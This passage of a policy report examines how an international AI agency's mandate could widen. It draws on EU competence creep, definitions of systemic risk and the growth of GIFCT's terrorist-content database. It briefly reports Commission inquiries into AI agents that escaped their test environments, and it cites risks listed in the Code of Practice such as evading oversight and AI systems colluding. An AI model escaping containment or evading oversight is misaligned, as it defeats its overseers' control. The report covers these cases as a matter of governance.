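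Article 352, known as the flexibility clause, looks more dangerous, but its use is restricted. It lets the EU act where this is "necessary" to attain one of the treaties' objectives and the treaties have not provided the power, wording close to the "measures necessary" in the specimen clause. Every government has to agree, and since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009 the EU can't use the clause to harmonize laws where another article forbids it. Germany's Constitutional Court has also required both houses of the German parliament to approve each use. Garben (2017), in *Competence Creep Revisited*, found only about 14 acts adopted under the clause since the Lisbon Treaty, none of them prominent.

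Measures under Article 114 need only a qualified majority of governments and the European Parliament's approval. Until 1987 harmonization also required unanimity, so no government could be outvoted on a measure and then challenge it in court. The voting rules probably explain better than the wording why lawmakers have relied so heavily on Article 114, which looks like the narrower clause.

### How competence creep works

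The EU's version of mandate drift is called competence creep. Garben, drawing on an earlier article by Weatherill, defines it as EU action in areas where the member states have given the EU no specific competence. Broad legislation under Article 114 is the best-known of several ways this happens.

Court rulings can expand the EU's reach without any new law. In the Bosman case, several governments argued that the EU had no say over the transfer rules of professional football because sport was a national matter. The Court replied that sport falls under EU law when it is an economic activity, so the free movement of workers applied. Football had to change its transfer system. Later rulings set aside national rules on minimum pay because those rules restricted companies' free movement, even though the treaty excludes pay from the EU's powers over social policy.

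Governments have also used soft law, meaning commitments and recommendations that are not legally binding. The treaty forbids the EU to harmonize education, but European governments reorganized their universities around bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees under the Bologna Process, a set of non-binding declarations made outside the EU's institutions. Garben argues that governments sometimes prefer such methods because they can tell voters that an international obligation requires a reform the governments already wanted. If she is right, member states were willing participants in many cases of competence creep.

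The EU has also gained ground through spending. *Revisiting Creeping Competences in the EU* (Citi, 2014) traces how the EU extended a treaty power over civilian research policy to security and defense research, which national governments had always controlled.

The EU has gained ground most forcefully through crisis lending. During the debt crisis that followed the 2008 financial crash, countries such as Greece, Ireland and Portugal received loans with detailed conditions. These covered pensions, health care, education and wage-setting, most of which the EU could not have harmonized by law. A government could refuse the conditions, but it then faced bankruptcy. Some of the money came from a fund that eurozone governments had created by a separate treaty, and the Court held in the Pringle case that they could do so.

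Garben argues that all this happened because a limit in the EU treaties usually restricts only the article it belongs to, as with the ban on harmonizing health laws. The drafters of an AI charter could avoid this by making each exclusion apply to everything the agency does, including its spending and recommendations.

She also considers broad legislation the least worrying form of creep, because ministers and the European Parliament have to vote for it in public. That is a fair argument about democracy, but it would be less reassuring to a government that lost the vote.

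### When the Court said no

In 1996 the Court had to decide whether the European Community, the EU's forerunner in these matters, could join the European Convention on Human Rights. No treaty article gave the Community this power, so the question was whether the flexibility clause did. In Opinion 2/94 the Court held that the clause could not widen the Community's powers beyond the framework of the treaty as a whole, and that joining would be a change of constitutional importance that required a treaty amendment. The member states later made that amendment in the Lisbon Treaty.

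This is the clearest case of judges requiring the states to formally approve an expansion. However, the Court gave up nothing by doing so and may have preferred this outcome, since joining would have let another court review its work.

The next test was a 1998 directive that banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco in the EU. Germany, which had been outvoted, sued, and in 2000 the Court annulled the directive. It was the first time the Court had struck down a harmonizing law for exceeding the EU's powers. The judges accepted that different national rules on newspaper advertisements could obstruct trade in newspapers. But they did not see how banning tobacco advertisements on ashtrays, parasols and cinema screens would make trade in those items easier. They added that the treaty did not give the EU "a general power to regulate the internal market".

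The judges did not object to the directive's health aims as such. They also declined to rely on its drafting history, although they knew officials had reworded the proposal more than once to stress the market and play down health.

In 2003, lawmakers passed a narrower directive on tobacco advertising that covered the press, radio, online services and some sponsorship. Governments addressed advertising on ashtrays in a non-binding recommendation. Germany sued again and lost in 2006. The Court said that a law need not have an actual link to cross-border trade in every situation it covers, so the directive could apply even to newspapers that were not sold abroad.

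The 2000 ruling restrained the EU, because the second directive left out much of what was in the first. But it also gave lawmakers phrases to use. A law must "genuinely" aim to improve the market, and future obstacles to trade must be "likely". Weatherill calls the case law a "drafting guide". Lawmakers copy the Court's terms into the recitals, the paragraphs at the start of a law that give its reasons, and judges then treat the recitals as evidence that the law meets the test.

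One example is the *Vodafone* ruling of 2010, on an EU law that capped what phone companies could charge for calls made while traveling in another member state. The law seemed to be aimed at high prices rather than at differences between national rules. The Court upheld it, reasoning that governments were likely to introduce their own, differing price caps. Its evidence was the law's recitals, the European Commission's own assessment of the proposal and what the Commission had said at the hearing. The Court did not address the objection that governments had little reason to act, since a national cap would hurt their own phone companies and mostly help foreign visitors. Miguel Maduro, the Advocate General who gave the judges an independent opinion on the case, had not thought the test for preventing future obstacles was met.

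Weatherill found few exceptions. In 2006 the Court annulled a decision on giving airline passengers' data to the American authorities, because the decision concerned public security and criminal law. Three years later it upheld a law that made phone and internet companies keep their customers' data for use in fighting crime, reasoning that the law regulated businesses. The Court struck that law down in 2014 for violating privacy rights, not for exceeding the Union's powers.

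Counting annulments probably understates the Court's influence, because nobody can count the proposals that officials abandoned on legal advice. Still, these cases suggest that if an AI agency had to explain how each of its orders helped prevent a catastrophe, its lawyers would draft a well-written justification and include it in every order. A reviewing court would need evidence from someone other than the agency to know whether that justification was true.

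### A challenge from Germany's Constitutional Court

National judges have sometimes tried to limit the EU's powers when the EU's Court would not. In 2015 the European Central Bank began buying government bonds on a large scale to raise inflation. The treaties give the EU power over monetary policy in the eurozone, but economic policy remains mainly with the member states, and buying bonds affects both. The EU's Court upheld the purchases in 2018.

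In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected that ruling. It held that the EU's Court had not properly examined whether the purchases were proportionate, and that both the ruling and the European Central Bank's decisions exceeded the powers Germany had conferred. It barred Germany's central bank from taking part in the purchases after three months unless the European Central Bank showed that it had weighed the program's economic side effects, such as those on savers.

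The European Central Bank supplied documents, the German government and parliament accepted them, and the purchases continued. The European Commission began proceedings against Germany in 2021 and dropped them the same year. The German judges had shown that a member state's court could threaten to pull its country out of a major program, but they obtained a fuller explanation and the program did not shrink.

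### Minimum wages and an express exclusion

Despite the treaty's exclusion of pay, the EU adopted a directive on adequate minimum wages in October 2022. Denmark, supported by Sweden, asked the Court to annul the whole directive. Müller and Schulten report in *Minimum wages in Europe* that various legal observers had also argued that the EU had no authority to pass such a law.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 11 November 2025 that the exclusion covers only "direct interference" in setting pay. According to its press release, *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive* (2025), the EU's power over working conditions would have little substance left if the exclusion covered every measure that has some link with pay or some effect on it.

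Two provisions failed this test. One listed criteria, such as the cost of living and long-term productivity, that countries with a legal minimum wage had to consider when setting it. The other prevented those countries from lowering a minimum wage that rises and falls automatically with an index. The rest of the directive survived, including its rules on promoting collective bargaining. Arabadjieva and Katsaroumpas (2025), in *The CJEU ruling on the Adequate Minimum Wages Directive*, consider this the most momentous judgment for European trade unions since the Court's rulings on pay and free movement nearly two decades earlier.

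An express exclusion did more here than a general statement of purpose would have, because it gave the judges a reason to remove particular provisions from a law whose broad aim they accepted. But they read the exclusion narrowly, and courts could read one in an AI charter the same way. If the charter excluded "speech" from the agency's powers, a court might stop the agency from ordering an article's removal but let it require companies to test how their models discuss elections.

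### The yellow card

The principle of subsidiarity is also a political check on the EU. In areas it shares with its members, the EU should act only if they cannot achieve the aim well enough by themselves and the EU can do it better. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* cites a 2021 working paper which found that the Court had never annulled a measure for breaching this principle. Weatherill explains that a challenge is difficult because, if a law aims to set one rule for the whole EU, no country can achieve that alone.

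The Lisbon Treaty therefore let national parliaments object to a proposal within eight weeks. Each country's parliament has two votes, split between its chambers if it has two. Under the "yellow card" procedure, if objections reach a third of the votes, or a quarter for proposals on police and criminal justice, the Commission must review its proposal but may keep it. Under the "orange card" procedure, if objections reach a majority and the Commission still keeps its proposal, the Council or the European Parliament can reject it immediately.

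National parliaments have issued three yellow cards and no orange ones. The first, in May 2012, concerned a proposal on the right to strike. By Kreilinger's (2016) count, 12 parliaments or chambers with 19 votes objected. The Commission withdrew the proposal but denied that it had breached subsidiarity, so political opposition may have mattered more than the legal argument. In 2013, 14 chambers objected to a proposed European public prosecutor, and in 2016, 14 objected to new rules on workers posted abroad. The Commission kept both proposals.

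Parliaments in many countries have to coordinate quickly, and they differ greatly in how much they care. Between 2010 and 2014 the Swedish parliament sent 50 objections, while the parliaments of Estonia, Hungary and Slovenia sent one each. The yearly total across the EU rose from 9 in 2020 to 34 in 2022 without triggering a new card.

The procedure also does little for anyone worried about mandates. A parliament can use it to object that the member states could do the job themselves, but it is not meant for the objection that the EU has no power to do the job at all. A lawsuit may be more useful to a determined minority. In August 2024 the French National Assembly became the first national parliament to sue over subsidiarity, challenging an EU asylum law, and only 60 of its 577 members were needed to start the case.

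### Regulating AI through the internal market

*The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly?*, a study of EU rules on digital finance, notes that the EU treaties contain no power over digital technology and describes Article 114 as having a nearly monopolistic role in this field. The EU's AI Act of 2024 rests on that article and on Article 16, which covers the protection of personal data. Even the Act's category of systemic risk refers to a model's impact on the EU market.

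In 2022, while governments were still negotiating the Act, the Council's lawyers rejected the treaty article on police cooperation as a further legal basis. Statewatch's *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis "is not justified"* quotes their opinion at length. They saw the proposal as a product-safety law that sorted AI systems into four categories of risk, not as a law about policing, even though police forces use some of these systems. The police would still have to follow its rules, which applied to everyone who used such systems. The law could therefore regulate police work "incidentally", without relying on a treaty power over policing.

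National security has firmer protection. Under Article 4 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, it "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The AI Act accordingly excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. But if an intelligence agency shares its face-recognition system with the ordinary police, the system no longer serves only national security, and the Act applies to it.

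Lawyers disagree about whether a power over markets can support a law that also aims to protect fundamental rights. According to Zisu (2025), critics such as Veale and Borgesius object that this legal basis neglects the constitutional side of AI. Zisu replies that the Court has accepted laws with non-commercial aims as long as they contribute indirectly to the market. The Court's test is stricter than that, since a law's object must "genuinely" be to improve the market. But lawmakers can meet this test too, because governments were always likely to regulate AI differently, and a company that had to satisfy 27 sets of rules would face real obstacles. Once lawmakers establish this, the case law lets concern for rights shape the common rule. Marušić (2025), in *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights*, sees the result as a move from a common market to a "common regulated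 market" with public aims built into it.

Basing a law on the EU's power to regulate the internal market can also limit protection. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, points out that the Act fully harmonizes the duties of companies that provide high-risk AI systems so that the systems can circulate freely. Member countries therefore generally cannot impose stricter duties on those companies. But Gill-Pedro argues that the Act sets only a minimum for the rights assessments that public bodies must make before using such a system, so countries may demand more.

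The EU used the same power, which allows it to remove obstacles to trade, to pass the European Media Freedom Act, which includes rules on public broadcasters. While governments were discussing the law, the Council's lawyers accepted Article 114 as its basis on the condition that the text explain how its provisions on public media and media mergers would improve the market, Agence Europe reported. This is what Weatherill meant by a drafting guide. Hungary asked the Court to annul the law, and the case was still pending in January 2026, according to Liberties (2026), a civil liberties group.

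### What an AI agency would lack

Governments, EU institutions and, in some circumstances, individuals can ask the EU's Court to annul all or part of an EU law. Much EU law also has direct effect, so people and companies can rely on it in national courts, which must set aside any national law that conflicts with it. A frontier AI agency created by treaty would probably have no such court, and its rules would probably not have direct effect.

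Without a court or the power to bind companies directly, the agency could not easily expand through court rulings the way the EU did in the Bosman case. An order that exceeded its mandate would reach a company only if the company's government chose to enforce it. But a government that lost a vote in the agency would have no court in which to challenge the decision, as Germany did successfully in 2000 and Denmark did with partial success in 2025.

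Powerful members could manage without a court, because they could ignore an order they thought unlawful. A small country that depended on the agency for access to AI chips or models would need one, because its position would be closer to that of the countries that borrowed during the debt crisis, which were only formally free to refuse.

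## How does an elastic definition of risk widen a mandate?

An agency created to prevent "catastrophic risks" can do more whenever someone interprets "risk" more broadly, and there may be no court to correct that interpretation. A legal definition of risk can be strict or loose about five things: which hazards it covers, how severe the harm must be, how closely the regulated activity must be connected to the harm, how much proof the regulator needs, and who decides. Regulators of finance, online platforms and AI have all used a loose concept, systemic risk, which means harm that spreads through a whole system or society. Their record suggests that a definition can leave open which hazards count without covering almost everything, as long as its other parts stay strict.

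### The five parts of a definition

Suppose a treaty let an agency stop an AI model only if tests showed that the model would give decisive help in making a biological weapon likely to kill more than 1,000 people, and only if an independent court agreed. The agency could then stop very few models.

If the treaty covered every hazard and not only biological weapons, the agency could also stop a model capable of cutting off power to a country's hospitals, though the floor of 1,000 deaths would still exclude most AI products. If the treaty covered only biological weapons but lowered the floor to "significant harm", the agency could act on a model that might help someone infect a single family. If "decisive help" became "any contribution", it could act on a translation tool that had helped a terrorist read a foreign textbook. If the agency had to show only that a model could foreseeably give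 such help, it could stop models that nobody had tested. If the agency made the final decision itself, it would settle most doubtful cases in its own favor.

The effects of small changes to several parts of a definition multiply. If a definition has four independent tests, for hazard, severity, causation and proof, and one in ten AI products meets each test, then one product in 10,000 meets all four. If negotiators relax every test so that one product in five meets it, 16 in 10,000 meet all four. A government that examined each amendment separately would see only a doubling. Real tests overlap, so the actual numbers would differ.

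The specimen clause leaves open how probable a risk must be and who judges it. It also names no hazards, its only measure of severity is the word "catastrophic", and a system only has to "pose" a risk to be covered.

### Systemic risk in finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. With a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary's, the Council can designate a financial company that isn't a bank, such as an insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve. According to the Council's summary in the Federal Register (2023), it can do this if the company's "material financial distress or activities" could threaten the country's financial stability. Congress didn't say how large the threat must be, and "could" is a low standard of proof. But the power covers only financial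 companies, and a company can challenge its designation in court.

MetLife, a large life insurer, sued after the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated it systemically important in December 2014. The Council had assumed that MetLife was in severe distress and examined what would follow, although its own 2012 guidance said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to distress. In March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, rescinded the designation, finding that the Council had abandoned this step without admitting it. She also faulted the Council for not estimating the losses that MetLife's failure would cause and for refusing to consider what regulation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018.

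Collyer's decision shows that a court can make a regulator prove more than the word "could" seems to require. But she relied heavily on a definition that the Council had written itself and was free to change.

The Council then rewrote it repeatedly. In 2019, under the first Trump administration, it decided to deal with risky activities across a market before considering any single company, to weigh costs against benefits, and to assess how likely a company was to get into trouble. In 2023, under the Biden administration, it dropped those requirements. In March 2026 it proposed restoring most of the 2019 approach, according to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), in a vote that Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, reports was unanimous. The proposal was still pending in July, when the watchdog at the agency that insures American bank deposits audited the designation process (FDIC OIG,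 2026). The auditors declined to judge whether the 2023 guidance was sufficient because they expected the revisions to change the process materially.

The Council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, and by late 2018 none was still designated, though Congress had not changed the two designation standards. An elastic definition can therefore shrink a regulator's reach as well as extend it, depending on who holds office. This fits Liu's finding that international organizations expand or contract with the interests of their most powerful member.

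Under the 2026 proposal, the Council would also add "impediments to economic growth and economic security" to its list of common vulnerabilities, with regulatory requirements as one example, and remove "destabilizing activities" (KPMG, 2026). The Council, which was created to prevent financial crises, could then treat regulation itself as a threat to stability. An AI safety agency could similarly decide that slow progress in AI was a catastrophic risk, since people also die when medicines are delayed. It would then have a reason to promote AI development, which its founders wanted it to restrain.

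### Systemic risk on online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 extended the term "systemic risk" well beyond finance. Article 34 requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services. The Act never defines systemic risk, but it lists four groups of risks that the assessments must cover. These are illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and effects on public health, children, gender-based violence and people's well-being. The companies must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

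For civic discourse, a company must assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects", even minor ones. It considers severity and probability later, when it decides how much to do about a risk. The required causal link is loose, because the effects can come from a service's design or from how people use or misuse it.

Regulators have used this breadth. In July 2026 the EU's second annual report on these risks covered features that can foster "addiction-like behaviour", such as systems that recommend what to watch next, according to The Brussels Times' *EU report warns online platform design is driving harms for children*. Regulating such features may be sensible, but the risk they pose is very different from a chain of bank failures. The strictest limit in Article 34 is on who must comply, and small websites are exempt.

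### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

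"Society as a whole" excludes hardly any hazard, "significant" sets a vague minimum, and "reasonably foreseeable" requires little proof. The causal link is stricter. If "specific to" means that advanced capabilities must create the risk, the definition excludes harms that older models cause just as easily, however common those harms are.

The Act also limits which models are covered. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing this threshold, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument (EY, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek says R1 used too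 little computation to qualify automatically, but the Commission could still designate it for reasons such as its number of users.

The compute threshold is therefore a starting point that the Commission can depart from in either direction. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the drafters also expected the threshold to change as hardware and algorithms improve.

### Which risks must companies look for?

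Companies needed more guidance than Article 3(65) gave them. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to help show they comply with the Act. Over three drafts and a final text, the experts kept changing which risks every company had to assess.

DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists the six risks named in the November 2024 draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved automated research under loss of human oversight and kept the other five. It also listed additional risks for companies to consider, ending with any large-scale harm to interests as varied as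 economic stability, human agency and "non-human welfare".

The third draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in March 2025, moved discrimination to an optional list, along with privacy, financial stability and democratic processes. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that assessing many risks to rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

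The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the experts had read "specific to" as requiring a risk to result directly from a model's most advanced capabilities. CDT argued that scale should be enough, because the leading models will underlie a great many applications and amplify existing harms. It added that discrimination might meet even this narrow test, since some research had found that larger models were more prejudiced against speakers of African American English.

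CDT's second argument is better. If scale alone were enough, almost any harm from a popular model could be systemic, and the words "specific to" would exclude little. The Act does mention a model's reach, but as one way for a risk to have a significant impact on the market, which is a separate requirement. If advanced capabilities do make discrimination worse, though, it fits the definition as written. A charter for a frontier AI agency could lead to the same dispute, with each group of campaigners arguing that its concern is also a frontier risk.

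In the final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the experts specified four risks that every company must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers.

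The other risks did not stay optional, because a company must also list further risks that its model could pose and decide which are systemic. It must draw on examples that include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, concentration of power and false content. A listed risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. Companies must therefore look for a very wide range of risks but reduce a much narrower range. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights.

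The experts also left room for the Code to expand without amendment. Companies that sign it agree to interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and to take a precautionary approach where the science is incomplete. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum set, with further items implied. When a company compiles its list of risks, it must take account of relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so the Office can suggest new risks.

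The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment on who inside a company should manage systemic risk. It relies partly on the commitment's purpose and on effet utile, the EU principle of reading a rule so that it has practical effect. This purposive reading addresses a modest question, but someone could apply the same method to the list of risks, where the consequences would be larger.

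Companies still make many of the decisions. Each one sets its own criteria for an acceptable risk, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that they have considerable discretion even over how they evaluate biological risks. The results are hard to compare between companies, which is a drawback of letting the regulated company judge first.

### Enforcement since August 2026

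The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside testing of models and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data, which the Act regulates separately from systemic risk.

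On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from their test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

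So far the safety questions have stayed close to the center of the definition, on loss of control and cyberattacks, but four months of requests for information is a short record, and the Office had an obvious emergency to deal with. There are signs of wider interests. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of the Commission and the companies that signed the Code has discussed scenarios for harmful manipulation. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that, at its July meeting, the Office explained that evidence of how people use a model can feed into the assessment of systemic risk. That is reasonable, since some dangers appear only in use, but it also means that a rule about models leads companies to study their customers.

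### Counting deaths and dollars

American state legislators have tried to set numerical thresholds for the severity of harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve one of a closed list of hazards: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escapes the control of its developer or user; or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft. The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form.

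The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 set a higher casualty floor. It covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. After negotiations with the governor, they replaced this definition with one modeled on California's. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

These floors make arguments about severity easier to settle, but not arguments about probability. A near certainty of 40 deaths falls below California's floor. A one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths is covered if that chance is "material", but the law sets no minimum probability for a material risk.

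Inflation also makes a dollar floor less strict over time. At 3 percent a year, $1 billion loses half its value in about 24 years. That is already a small sum in financial markets, where a 1 percent fall in share price takes $10 billion off the value of a $1 trillion company. If falling share prices counted as property damage, the dollar floor would exclude very few market accidents, and keeping the rest out of the mandate would depend on the closed list of hazards.

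### Four systems under five definitions

To compare the definitions, suppose that four products run on a frontier model large enough to fall under both the European and Californian rules. One designs pathogens. Another is a bot that uses personal conversations to try to change how people vote. The third is a hiring tool, used by thousands of employers, that marks down applications from women. The last is a trading agent that could set off a market crash.

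| System | US financial stability test | Digital Services Act | AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | Specimen clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen-design model | No | Only if a very large platform or search engine offers or spreads it | Yes, a specified risk | Yes, if it gives expert-level help and could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Yes |
| Election-persuasion bot | No | Yes, on a very large platform | Yes, if it can manipulate people on a large scale | No, persuasion is not a listed hazard | Arguable |
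| Biased hiring tool | No | Only as part of a very large platform, such as a jobs site | The company must consider discrimination, but it may not count as systemic | No | Unlikely |
| Market-crashing trading agent | Possibly, if a financial company runs it | Unlikely | The company must consider economic security, but it may not count as systemic | Only if it escapes control or does something like theft, with large enough losses | Probably, for a severe crash |

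A safety agency doesn't have to cover a harmful product if another body does. In the case of the hiring tool, discrimination law already applies to employers, and the AI Act separately treats many hiring systems as high-risk.

The definitions differ most on the election bot. European legislators deliberately covered it in both of their laws, while California's left it out. Whether the specimen clause covers it is arguable. Preventing misuse can also turn into control of speech, which is a large subject of its own.

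### The case for elasticity

Legislators choose elastic definitions because they can't list hazards that nobody has thought of. SARS was not on the WHO's list in 2002, and the next serious AI accident may not fit California's list. With a closed list, a careless company also knows exactly what it can ignore. Numerical floors on harm have a related weakness, because they exclude near misses. A regulator who had to wait for 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage could not have acted on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

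Experts can foresee more than this argument suggests. A year before that attack, the Code had listed "colluding" with other AI systems and the capability to evade human oversight as possible sources of systemic risk. But this was an open list of things to investigate, so it supports using an elastic definition to find risks more than using one to order companies to stop.

An elastic definition of risk burdens the companies too. If a company can't tell in advance which harms count, it may prepare for all of them or for none. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face objected that even the short list of selected risks would shut out smaller developers. A longer or less certain list would presumably be worse for them.

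A charter could leave the types of hazard open and still be strict about severity and causation. For instance, it could cover any AI system likely to kill more than 1,000 people, by whatever means. That would include hazards nobody has imagined and exclude the hiring tool without having to name it. An official could still bring in the election bot by arguing that a manipulated vote might lead to war. Requiring that a system cause the deaths directly would rule out that argument, but it might also exclude the pathogen model, because a terrorist has to decide to use the pathogen. A better rule might exclude harm that depends on other people's lawful choices, such as how they vote. The agency would still have to estimate how likely the deaths were, and someone outside it would need enough technical knowledge to check the estimate.

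## How could preventing catastrophic misuse become control of content and speech?

An AI agency could start by keeping weapons instructions out of chatbots' answers and end up regulating political argument, through steps that each looked reasonable at the time. The best place to stop it is before it adds harms that work by changing people's minds. A filter for weapons instructions has a fairly clear target, but filtering persuasion requires somebody to judge which ways of convincing people are acceptable.

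### Five steps from weapons to opinion

The argument for each extension depends on a premise that may be false:

1. A model must not tell people how to make weapons that could kill thousands. This assumes that the model gives real help, beyond what a library or search engine already offers.
2. Companies must therefore filter what the model writes. This assumes that filtering works better than the alternatives, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data or checking who the user is.
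3. Companies must prove that their filters work. This assumes that nobody should simply take their word for it.
4. The filters must also stop other dangerous output, such as code for cyberattacks, manipulation and disinformation. This assumes that these are dangerous in the same way as weapons instructions and that a filter can recognize them.
5. Lawful opinion disappears along with the rest. This happens if the filters, or the cautious companies that run them, can't tell manipulation from ordinary argument.

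The first two premises are factual claims that will be true of some models. The demand for proof is reasonable too, but much depends on what counts as proof. A company could run its filter on test questions written by biologists, which would reveal nothing about its users. Or the international agency could ask for records of real conversations to see what the filter had missed, and would then be reading what people ask their chatbots. Either way, once a company has a testing team and a reporting deadline for one kind of output, adding a second kind takes little extra work.

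Cyberattacks and disinformation often appear together on lists of AI dangers, but they do harm differently. Malicious code does damage when it runs, while disinformation does harm only when somebody believes it and acts on it. An agency could therefore add cyberattacks to its list without judging anyone's opinions, but adding manipulation would require such judgments. The EU's Code of Practice already names manipulation among the risks that AI companies must assess.

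By the time lawful opinion is affected, it may be too late for a court to help. If a company refuses to discuss a subject because it fears a penalty, no one has an order to challenge.

### How a database of terrorist videos grew

Technology companies have extended a filter in this way before. In 2009 Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns an image of child sexual abuse into a hash, a numerical fingerprint that lets other companies recognize copies. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) recounts that social media companies hesitated to use the same method on terrorist material, because people disagree much more about what counts as terrorism. One technology officer predicted that once governments heard of such a database, "they would all come knocking". Despite these concerns, the companies had agreed to build the database by the end of 2016.

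In *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep*, Citron (2018) attributes the change to pressure from European governments. In 2008 YouTube took down 80 Al-Qaeda videos at the request of US Senator Joseph Lieberman but left many others up. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in 2015, European officials threatened the companies with legislation. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review reports of hate speech within 24 hours, and six months later they announced the shared database. Officials soon pressed them about "online radicalization" and "fake news" as well, including material that broke no European law. The companies' terms of service apply worldwide, so European pressure also changed what people in other countries could post.

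The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs the database. GIFCT says its criteria at first covered images and videos from groups on a UN Security Council sanctions list. In 2019, the year a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, GIFCT added attackers' recordings of their own violence. A Facebook executive told US senators that the companies had chosen to "expand the mandate". After a review in 2021, GIFCT also added attackers' manifestos and web addresses that lead to terrorist material. By then the database held 320,000 visually distinct hashes, according to ASIS International's *Tech Counterterrorism Organization Expands Focus to Include Ethnonationalists, Domestic Extremists*.

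GIFCT made these additions for a good reason, which was to correct a bias in counterterrorism toward Islamist groups that had left out much far-right violence. It also set limits in its *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022). Material that comes neither from a listed group nor from an attacker in a recent incident must meet four conditions. The producer must not be a government, must have a recognizable mark such as a logo or slogan, and must promote hatred of a protected category of people. The material must also call for violence. An essay against immigration that doesn't call for violence would fail this test, however hateful it was.

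The database's labels were less precise. In a later presentation, Douek pointed out that 72 percent of the database was labeled "glorification", a term without a clear definition, and that people had no remedy for mistakes. GIFCT now lets its members dispute a label, and its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* led to plans for greater accuracy and transparency during 2025.

GIFCT is good evidence that criteria widen once a filter exists, but weaker evidence that they come to cover opinion, since GIFCT kept to violence and published each change. Platforms moved into political content outside GIFCT. Douek describes them cooperating informally against foreign influence campaigns, while politicians and researchers cited PhotoDNA and GIFCT as models for tackling disinformation. An AI agency might likewise keep to a firm list of weapons and still give other bodies a method and a precedent for restricting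 other content. AI companies have already begun to join GIFCT. Its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) names Anthropic among seven new members, though GIFCT doesn't tell members what to remove.

### How well does AI persuade?

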